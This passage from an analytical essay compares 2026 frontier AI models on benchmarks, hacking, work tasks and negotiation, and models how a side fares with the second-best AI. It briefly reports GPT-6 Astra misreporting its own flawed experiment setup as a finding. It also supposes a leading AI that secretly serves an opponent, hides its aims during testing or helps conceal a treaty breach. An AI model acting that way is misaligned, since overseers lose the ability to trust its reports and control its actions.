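The size of the lead also depended on the hacking task. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known software flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other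 AI tools had already scanned. A defender searching its own code may therefore have lost less than an attacker by using another company's model.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on a more realistic network, in which the designers had planted no way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it with their safeguards switched off. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so the result shows how quickly the field has moved but not who leads it.

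### A tie on one test, double the score on another

By November the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how they and four other models did on tasks that Epoch's staff normally do, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of that standard on average, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

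The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was only weeks old. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which each model got 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment, with about as much background as a new employee would have. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65 percent in that round. Anthropic's next version did much better at this work, and OpenAI's did not.

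The Remote Labor Index shows an even larger lead for Fable. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index gives AI agents real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and counts how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 21.3 for Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison uses GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also chose which results to publish, though the same table includes a test of business workflows on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable, 53.9 percent to 51.4.

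Other tests put OpenAI ahead. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 very hard tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 19.3 percent of the tasks, Fable 5.2 completed 16.4 percent, and Google's best model completed 10.9 percent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable first overall, but puts Astra ahead at building interactive 3D scenes and at understanding and planning tasks for robots, where it scored 79 to Fable's 75.

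### Why the gap depends on the test

One reason is task difficulty. Suppose one model has an edge of 1 over another on the scale of the earlier tables, which multiplies its odds of completing any task by 2.7. On tasks that the weaker model completes half the time, the stronger one succeeds 73 percent of the time, a lead of 23 points. The same edge gives a lead of only about 3 points on easy tasks, where the two models succeed 95 and 98 percent of the time, and on very hard tasks, where they succeed 2 and 5 percent of the time.

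Mantell and Stewart also describe a similar result from Epoch, which had models play the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire. At the ordinary difficulty, the best models won more than 90 percent of their games. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent, and the other models won almost none. Testing only at the ordinary difficulty would have made the gap between the leaders and the rest look much smaller than it is.

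Scores also depend on whether graders give partial credit. Epoch's staff scored each piece of work against a list of requirements, so a model could get most of the marks for a report too flawed to publish. None of the six models in the November study met the full standard on a single task. If only tasks that met it had counted, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have tied at zero, although Fable scored 17 points higher. The Remote Labor Index counts only acceptable projects, so a model that improves a little can double its score there if much of its earlier work fell just short.

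Models from different companies are also good at different things. In early autumn, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index by 166 to 164. Astra had a record score in mathematics, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A combined index averages out these differences, so two models can tie on it and still be far apart on the task a buyer cares about.

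Another reason Epoch's work tasks separate the models may be that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks that need judgment than on clearly defined ones such as coding. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Such a mistake would be serious in an intelligence report, but a multiple-choice exam would be unlikely to reveal it.

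Two ways of scoring the same work can rank AI systems differently. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on a test of office work by 66.1 to 61.2 percent when the work is scored with a checklist. When the same test is scored with Elo, the rating system used for chess players, Opus is slightly ahead, by 1800 to 1785. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought Fable would not be appreciably better than Opus for most purposes, only for difficult, complex or long tasks.

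A supplier's restrictions can also hide an edge. Kan and colleagues point out that safety filters lower the scores of both Fable and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. When Anthropic's filters flag a question in cybersecurity or biology, they often pass it to a less capable model. A government that cannot get the filters removed should compare the models with filters on, though its opponent may have a different arrangement with the supplier.

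The most useful test for a side in a contest is the one most like the task that will decide the contest. In a cyber conflict, AISI's simulated attacks come close to that task. An overall index can show that two AI suppliers are broadly similar, but not that their systems would do equally well on the deciding task.

### How long a lead lasts

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed at the top of Artificial Analysis' index for roughly a year. Since the spring of 2024 the lead has changed hands more often, usually because of a small improvement.

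The lead changed even faster in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra at first led Epoch's index alone. By 23 October, Opus 5.5 had tied it at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, the same as Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced them at the top in November. In results Anthropic published on 9 November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a scientific research benchmark, compared with 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led the same benchmark.

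Mythos Preview's lead in hacking lasted longer. Epoch estimates that it was four or five months ahead of GPT-5.5. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had both reached 171 on Epoch's cyber index, passing Mythos Preview's 165. A customer who used only OpenAI's models would have been behind for part of the spring and summer, and level again by the autumn.

A side that doesn't trust any supplier can fall back on an open-weight model run on its own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far these models trail the most capable ones. The best open-weight model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the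 lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It considered the long-attack figure weaker evidence because it came from only a few simulated networks.

The gap may have stopped shrinking. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, was six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. It scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 at 162, while the best closed models had reached 171. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the difference between their estimates may not reflect a trend.

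A few months matter more when progress is fast. AISI measures the difficulty of a hacking task by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend. AISI could not tell how far above, because it had only six tasks longer than eight hours and the two models completed nearly all of them. The evaluation group METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

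These leads are short by the standards of most industries, but a contest may be shorter. Speedo had the best swimsuit for about as long as Mythos Preview led in hacking, which was long enough to cover the Olympics.

### What buyers choose

Buyers of AI often switch models. Demirer and colleagues studied business use of AI in 2025, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The most-used model on OpenRouter usually held that position for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

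No model led in every use. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, but people who used AI for translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. Even at the 90th percentile of usage, ranked by benchmark score, the models buyers chose scored well below the best available. For most of these businesses' uses, the leading model's edge was not worth its price.

Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score on Artificial Analysis' index, yet they never had more than 30 percent of the usage. If the index measured everything buyers care about, the cheaper models should have taken most of the market. Some buyers probably stay with closed models out of habit or because they trust the company. Others may see real differences in quality that the index doesn't measure. Epoch's October study supports the quality explanation, because the open models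 in it struggled even with well-defined tasks.

Buyers also don't treat models from different companies as close substitutes. When Anthropic released a new version of its mid-range Sonnet model, most of the demand came from older Sonnets and little from rival companies' models. More than half of the businesses on Azure used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several gave more than 90 percent of their work to one, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of the others as experimenting. A business that has tried the runner-up on a tenth of its work is better prepared to switch than one that has never tried it, but it would still have to move the rest.

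OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and nearly half of recent usage was for programming. The data don't include defence ministries. The study ends in 2025, and prices have changed since then.

In November 2026 the two leading suppliers charged the same standard prices. Anthropic cut the price of Fable per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output. OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20 percent, to the same levels. This is roughly what price competition between nearly equal sellers should produce, but companies care about the cost of a finished task, and models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. By cost per task, OpenAI had the best offer at most price levels, according to Artificial Analysis. Its GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task,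 only weeks after Astra had led Epoch's index.

The market therefore shows little sign that the developer of a slightly better model can demand much from ordinary customers. Most of them are not competing with a rival for a single prize, and many do not need the best model.

### Opus against Haiku

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare case of better and worse models bargaining with each other over people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each got $100 to spend. AI agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals for them in a company messaging channel, without consulting them again. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

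Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the same people offered the same goods in every run, the researchers could compare the price an item sold for when Opus handled it with the price when Haiku did.

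On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was worth 12 or 13 percent. Some differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, which is a lot because each person took part in only about five deals in the real market. The price figures could slightly overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it also found better opportunities.

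In the real market, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. By a rough calculation, someone who made the same number of deals with Haiku instead of Opus would have been about $14 worse off on about $116 of purchases and sales, and most of that money would have gone to the people they traded with. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, sellers would gain $2.68 an item from their own agents and lose about as much to the buyers' agents, so the group as a whole would gain little from better haggling. Each person would still have a reason to pay up to $14 to avoid being the only one with Haiku. The leader in a two-sided contest profits from the same fear, but the amounts here are far smaller.

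The people with Haiku did not notice that they had done worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

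The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered and could afford to lose a few dollars. A government would look harder at a deal that mattered, but it couldn't find the difference the way Anthropic did, by running the market again with the same people, the same goods and a different model. A side that loses a war cannot repeat it with the other AI, so it would have to guess whether it had a worse supplier, a worse plan or bad luck.

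Customers won't pay for an improvement they cannot detect, so a leader whose edge is real but hard to see has less leverage. A reputation for being the best strengthens a supplier even if it no longer is. Even specialists can be wrong for a while about which system is better, as the first comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed. The Pentagon's staff could at least try Claude and its replacements on the same work.

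Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less.

There is little other evidence of this kind. Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about how a model's size affects negotiations. It also notes a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions and characteristics did affect how well their agents performed. If that is right, the choice of model would be less decisive, because some of the outcome depends on the user.

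### How steep these contests are

Project Deal looks like a contest in which the stronger model gained only a modest advantage. Opus and Haiku were one company's best and smallest models, and the gap between them was larger than the gap between today's two leaders, but it moved prices by only about an eighth. One reason the effect was small is that owners had told their agents roughly what they would accept, so a clever opponent could take only part of the gain from each trade. Another is that each item was a small, separate deal, so a bad price for the bicycle did not affect the price of the snowboard.

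Benchmark scores can roughly indicate how often each side would win a contest with one prize. Suppose two otherwise equal sides attempt the same kind of task at the same time, repeating it until one succeeds and the other fails. If one side's AI succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other's 30 percent, the first side wins a given round with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent, and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent. The remaining rounds are draws. The first side therefore wins 42 of every 54 decisive rounds, or 78 percent. As before, the share of a monopolist's leverage that survives competition is about twice this win rate, minus one.

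| Test | Better AI | Other AI | Better AI's side wins | Share of monopoly leverage that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert hacking tasks | GPT-5.5, 71.4 percent | Mythos Preview (early version), 68.6 percent | 53 percent | 7 percent |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3 percent | Fable 5.2, 16.4 percent | 55 percent | 10 percent |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2, 41.3 percent | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8 percent | 73 percent | 46 percent |
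| AISI's simulated network attack | Mythos Preview (newer version), 60 percent | GPT-5.5, 30 percent | 78 percent | 56 percent |

The Elo ratings for office work give a similar range. Elo uses the same logistic formula as the earlier tables, in different units. On the usual chess scale, Fable 5.2's 216-point lead over GPT-6 Astra means judges would prefer its work about 78 percent of the time. Opus 5.5's 15-point lead over Fable means judges would prefer Opus's work 52 percent of the time.

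If a single round decided the contest, today's gaps would leave the leader with between a fifteenth and a little over half of a monopolist's leverage. The lower figures come from cases where the runner-up is almost equal to the leader. The higher ones come from tests with long, complicated tasks, which most resemble the work of a general staff or an intelligence agency.

The table assumes that the two AIs' failures are unrelated, which could be badly wrong. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra could do every GDPx task that Fable can, and a few more. Fable would then never succeed where Astra failed, so Astra would win every decisive round, and its 3-point lead would preserve all of the monopoly leverage. That extreme is unlikely, since Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering. But models that learn from similar data probably fail at many of the same tasks, which makes the contest steeper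 than the table suggests. Settling the question would take both models' results on each task over many attempts, because average scores don't show how often the models fail at the same tasks.

Repeating the contest also increases the leader's advantage. Based on the GDPx scores, Astra's side wins 55 percent of decisive rounds, but it would win a majority of 101 such rounds about 84 percent of the time. Fewer than a third of attempts would be decisive, so 101 decisive rounds would take about 340 attempts. At one attempt an hour, they would be finished in two weeks, and a lead like Astra's might well last that long. It might not last the eleven months needed at one attempt a day, since the top of Epoch's index changed at least twice between September and November.

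## How can a side make do with the second-best AI?

A side can reduce the leader's leverage by running the second-best AI more, by copying the leader, or by relying on its own troops and industry. It can also choose the second-best AI because it trusts that AI more, or reach an agreement with its opponent.

### More attempts from a weaker model

In AISI's simulated network attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 30 percent of its attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in 60 percent. If attempts are independent, GPT-5.5 has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, which is higher than Mythos Preview's chance in one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports a real case in which eight attempts by a smaller model could match or beat one by a larger model, at lower cost.

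But the opponent can try again too. If both sides make three attempts, the side with Mythos Preview succeeds 94 percent of the time. Extra attempts make up for a weaker AI only if the side using it has more computing power than its opponent, or if neither side is in a hurry. After ten attempts each, the side with the weaker AI has a 97 percent chance of success and the other side almost 100 percent, so the better AI gives little advantage unless it matters who succeeds first.

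Extra attempts also help only if a side can tell which of them worked. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five cheap models up to four times their normal computing allowance and compared them with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. The cheap models did best at programming, where they could test a program on the examples that came with the problem. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 91 of 100 problems in one attempt and 97 when it could choose between two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 in one attempt, as did Opus after the researchers supplied a missing software library.

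Another model, GLM-5, wrote three programs for each problem, and at least one was correct for 88 problems. When GLM-5 had to choose which program to submit, it submitted a correct one for only 55, often because it failed to name a choice at all. Submitting the program that passed the most examples would have raised the total to 87.

The cheaper models still trailed Opus where checking was harder. In mathematics, Flash improved from 46 to 52 correct answers out of 60, while Opus got 57 and cost less per problem at DeepSeek's full prices. In tasks that required a series of actions in everyday apps, Opus completed 148 of 160 and the best cheap model 82. Flash completed 78, but only 55 when it stopped to review its work every two steps. A wrong action in these tasks changes the situation, so a model cannot simply start again after a bad attempt. Most military decisions are also hard to undo,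 though planning and code-breaking leave more room for trial and error.

Some tasks are beyond a weaker model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI gave successive models much larger token budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, but nearly doubling it on a software engineering test added only 0.3. Newer models differed from older ones mainly in solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably. They did not always use fewer tokens. In the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it had used its 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general pattern in which extra computing helps most when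 a model is competent but still fails often, while a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures.

Extra computing, where it helps, is an expensive substitute for a better model. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to a model's success rate at hacking, so closing a large gap takes an enormous budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, ten times as many tokens took models up to 59 percent further. With the budget fixed, the average number of steps completed in the 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026.

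In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), models trained with a tenth as much computing power as others needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score on a test of difficult science questions (1.6 million versus 111,000). The paper's summary gives a higher rate, equivalent to 25 times as many. At these rates, a side with twice as many computers for running its AI could match an opponent whose model took 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computing to train. Past a certain number of tokens, however, more computing no longer helped.

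### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

The best-known argument for quantity over quality comes from cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it showcased old flaws the model had found in widely used software. They included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take complete control of some machines, and a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD.

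AISLE, which builds its own AI system for finding such flaws, tried cheap models on the same code. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-120B worked out the whole problem and a second model came close, but another labeled the code robust.

AISLE had given the models the function that contained each flaw, along with some background, while Mythos had to find the function itself. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep gave five public models the whole file instead, with eight attempts per file. Only one of the 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file and two of the 40 on the FreeBSD file named the right function as the main problem and explained part of what was wrong with it. Most of the difficulty was in knowing where to look. When Semgrep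 supplied only the right function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time.

False alarms were a second problem. After a reader's complaint, AISLE gave six of its models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120B identified the code as safe all three times, and three models reported a flaw every time. A defender who has to check thousands of such reports may be no better off than before.

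In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the first objection with a program that sent each of the roughly 35,000 files in the core of FreeBSD to a very cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano. The model wrote a short briefing on each file, looked for flaws and then tried to refute its own findings. Hundreds of findings survived. Fort's team checked the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD and tests of six models, cost less than $100. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-nano was given the complete file containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found, and it found the flaw in two of three runs.

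Fort concedes that this method would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found, and he does not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, reports that a more elaborate workflow reproduced the showcase findings with older Claude models and the open model GLM-5.1.

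Better tools can replace much of a better model for a defender, who can search its own code for weeks. Attacking is harder. Mythos had to fit more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through an opening of about 304 bytes, and did so by spreading them over 15 requests. None of AISLE's models proposed this, and nobody tested the alternatives they suggested. An opponent with Mythos can also use it in the same workflow, so the tools narrow the gap only where the weaker model already does the job well enough.

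### Copying the leader

A developer can also *distill* a better model by sending it many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This doesn't require the better model's weights. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, says that distillation is a major reason why Chinese models have caught up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests, and the White House's science office has issued a memo about the practice.

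Elbaum partly infers his case from China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power. He puts it at only about 15 percent and reasons that Chinese companies could not have caught up by training alone, but he says the effect of distillation is hard to measure. One of his examples also makes copying look cheaper than it is. Stanford researchers produced a capable model for $600 in 2023, but they started from a model that Meta had already trained, so the $600 covered only the last step.

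Ideas spread even without distillation. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built one, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI companies publish many of their methods, and AI chips are on sale around the world.

Elbaum replies that a copier is always copying the previous model. He wants the Pentagon to pay AI companies for exclusive use of each new model before its public release. If the leader releases a model every five months and a rival needs three months to copy it, the rival is behind for three months out of every five and level for the other two. If the Pentagon gets each model two months early, the rival is always behind.

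Copying also requires access to the leading AI's answers, which a side would lose if the leader worked only for the opponent on a closed military network. A side therefore has to make its copy while it is still a customer. If the leader then left, the copy would be a better fallback than the runner-up for some months, which weakens the leader's threat to leave, but it would quickly become outdated. If the leader has aims of its own, a model trained to imitate it might also pick up some of them.

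### Can an army use a lead of a few months?

The Cipher Brief, a national security website, put the American lead over open Chinese models at three to seven months and called it "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint". It argued that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so the models they use are old in any case. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. He said most military AI programmes stall between the prototype and a system people trust.

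A lead in AI survives slow adoption if both sides are equally slow. If two armies each take 30 months to put a new model to use, the one that gets its models three months earlier will still be three months ahead in the field. The lead disappears only if the army with the better AI takes longer to put it to use. With a delay of about 30 months, taking 10 percent longer is enough to erase a three-month lead.

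This protection weakens as armies integrate new models faster. Dotterrer reports that the Pentagon has told its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If both armies managed that, being 10 percent slower would add three days, and a three-month lead in models would be decisive again. AI may make such speed possible, because much of integration is programming, which even cheap models now do well. The Pentagon moved its Maven system off Claude in about half a year, faster than contractors had expected.

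Even if the programming is quick, people and rules may still slow adoption. Dotterrer, who thinks the speed of adoption will decide the competition, complains that officers who go through the US Army's AI training programme are promoted less often than their peers. The Cipher Brief says most military AI needs a connection that an enemy would try to cut. An AI that attacks computer networks directly faces far fewer of these delays, so a lead of a few months probably matters most in cyberattacks.

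Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that better decisions would reliably win wars, however quickly an army used them. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose a good part of the time. Germany conquered France in 1940 by gambling that the French and British would not notice the main attack in time. A better mind might have found the best gamble, but the plan would still have been risky. Any weapon that gives one side an advantage also becomes the other side's first target, as drones have in Ukraine.

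If Weisiger is right, a small edge does not greatly change the odds in a war between advanced armies, and a side with good defences can manage with the second-best AI. He also thinks nuclear weapons rule out an attack on a country's core interests. But a political faction struggling for control of a government has neither fortifications nor a nuclear deterrent. Luck also helps the weaker side less when an AI makes thousands of small decisions instead of a single gamble, because it averages out.

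### Trusting the weaker AI more

A side gains less from a better AI that might betray it. Suppose two sides are equal and the opponent uses the best AI. If the side also uses the best AI, it has an even chance of winning, unless the AI is secretly working for the opponent, in which case the side loses. If it uses the second-best AI, which it trusts completely, its chance of winning is lower because its AI is weaker.

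The side should turn the leading AI down if the chance of betrayal is greater than 1 − *q*/*p*, where *p* is its chance of winning with a loyal leader and *q* is its chance with the runner-up. This threshold is also the largest share of its winnings that the side would have promised to a leader it trusted. The third column of the table shows the threshold for different capability edges. The last column covers a leader that is loyal to nobody and has the same probability of failing whichever side uses it at the decisive moment. A side that relies on the runner-up then wins whenever the leader fails the opponent.

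| Leader's edge (*d*) | Chance of winning with the trusted runner-up | Chance of betrayal that cancels the edge, if the leader may favour the opponent | The same, if the leader may fail either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.5 | 37.8 percent | 24 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 | 11.9 percent | 76 percent | 43 percent |
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 99 percent | 50 percent |

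With a small edge, a 5 percent chance of betrayal is enough to make the second-best AI the better choice. Doubts too small to make a side switch still reduce what the leader can charge. At *d* = 0.5, an evenly matched side would pay a fully trusted leader up to 12 percent of the prize. If it sees a 10 percent chance that the leader favours the opponent, it would pay at most 7 percent.

The stronger side has the most reason to be careful. If it has a 99.3 percent chance of winning when both sides use the leading AI, then at *d* = 0.5 it should refuse that AI if the chance of betrayal is above 0.4 percent. Its opponent, with a 0.7 percent chance of winning, has so little to lose that it should accept a risk of up to 39 percent. An AI that nobody trusts would therefore be adopted first by sides that are losing.

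In a steep contest, being more trustworthy makes up for little lost capability. At *d* = 5, a side would have to be almost sure that the leading AI was working for the opponent before the runner-up became the better choice. The runner-up may betray the side too. If the chance of that is 10 percent, then at *d* = 0.5 the leader's chance of betrayal must exceed 32 percent, rather than 24 percent, before the runner-up is the better choice. All these probabilities are guesses, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a more capable AI, which may be better at hiding its aims.

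Governments sometimes turn down AI systems they distrust, but usually when they lose little by doing so. The Cipher Brief notes that Congress has banned the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. They could use better American models instead. The Pentagon gave up more when it dropped Claude, though it had several other suppliers and was not in a close contest.

### Dividing the prize instead of fighting

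A side that expects to lose with the second-best AI can also try to avoid the contest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides know it. His answer begins with a simple model. Suppose two sides with equal chances of winning are contesting a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Such a division always exists if war is costly and the sides agree on their chances, because they can share what war would destroy (20 in this example).

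Settling does not by itself remove the leader's leverage. If the leader joins B with an edge of 2, A's chance of winning falls to 12 percent, and war is worth 2 to A and 78 to B. They can still settle, but A gets 2 to 22 instead of 40 to 60. If they split the saving from avoiding war equally, A gets 12 instead of 50. To avoid this loss, A would pay the leader up to 38, the same as if the two sides were going to fight.

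Fearon mainly asked why such settlements fail. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to mislead the other. Suppose each side secretly believes that its own AI has an edge of just 0.5. Each then expects to win 62 percent of the time, so war seems worth 52 to each. No division of 100 can give both 52, so they fight, even though at most one of them can be right.

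The two sides could in theory compare their strength first, but a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong, so claims prove little. A strong side may also want to hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians thought little of Japan's army, and a historian Fearon cites suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been part of the reason. The problem is worse with AI, because a side that proved its strength by revealing a flaw in its opponent's networks would help the opponent repair it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AIs and people, and adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that such a war would be unlike any before it.

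The other main reason is that a side may be unable to commit to the terms. Suppose the sides are equal today, but both expect A's AI to have an edge of 2 next year. A would like to offer B half the prize permanently, but next year A could demand 78 to 98 and B would have to accept. B expects 40 from fighting now and about 12 from waiting, so it may attack at once, although both would prefer a lasting deal. Goldstein expects rapid AI progress to produce many such shifts in power, and proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

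Some prizes, such as control of a government, also seem impossible to divide. Fearon thought this was a weak explanation for war, because rivals can take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Powell (2006) argued that it is another commitment problem. Two factions could take turns in office if each trusted the other to leave, but the first to govern would control the police and the leading AI, and might refuse to step down.

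### Refusing the leader together

The two sides could agree that neither will use the leader. Each would keep its even chance of winning, or half the prize in a settlement. The leader would have no leverage, because it can pressure one side only by threatening to help the other, and that threat doesn't work if the other side won't accept its help.

But, as with a pact to pay the leader nothing, each side would gain by cheating. At *d* = 2 the gain is 38, and the leader can offer its help for almost nothing to break the agreement. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *c*, after which the odds return to even and the cheat pays a penalty. Cheating does not pay if the penalty is larger than

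38 × (1 − *c*) / *c*

The penalty must be more than 38 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, but about 4 is enough if they catch nine in ten. A would-be cheat must also believe that the other side will impose it. If the penalty is a war in which each side loses 10, the injured side may prefer to overlook the offence.

Secret use of an AI is hard to detect, because inspectors outside a data centre cannot see which model it is running. Training a new model is easier to notice, because it needs a very large number of chips. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, relies on this difference in its proposal for an international halt to superintelligence development. The proposal would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require governments to approve and oversee those above 10²². Ruiloba Portilla studied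 extra computing to check for a loophole, since a state might train a smaller model within the limit and run it for longer. He concluded that the limits would still work because the gains from running a model longer level off, but that they should leave a margin for those gains.

A ban on training would not stop a side from using a leading AI that already exists. An AI with its own aims would also have a strong interest in breaking the agreement, and it could help a customer hide the breach.

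The two sides may also be giving up different things. If one side's country is home to the developer of the leading AI, that side would be trading a likely victory for an even chance and would want a larger share of the prize in return. After the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to set up a protocol on AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that such talks were possible "because we are in the lead". China may disagree about how long it should accept terms that reflect that lead.

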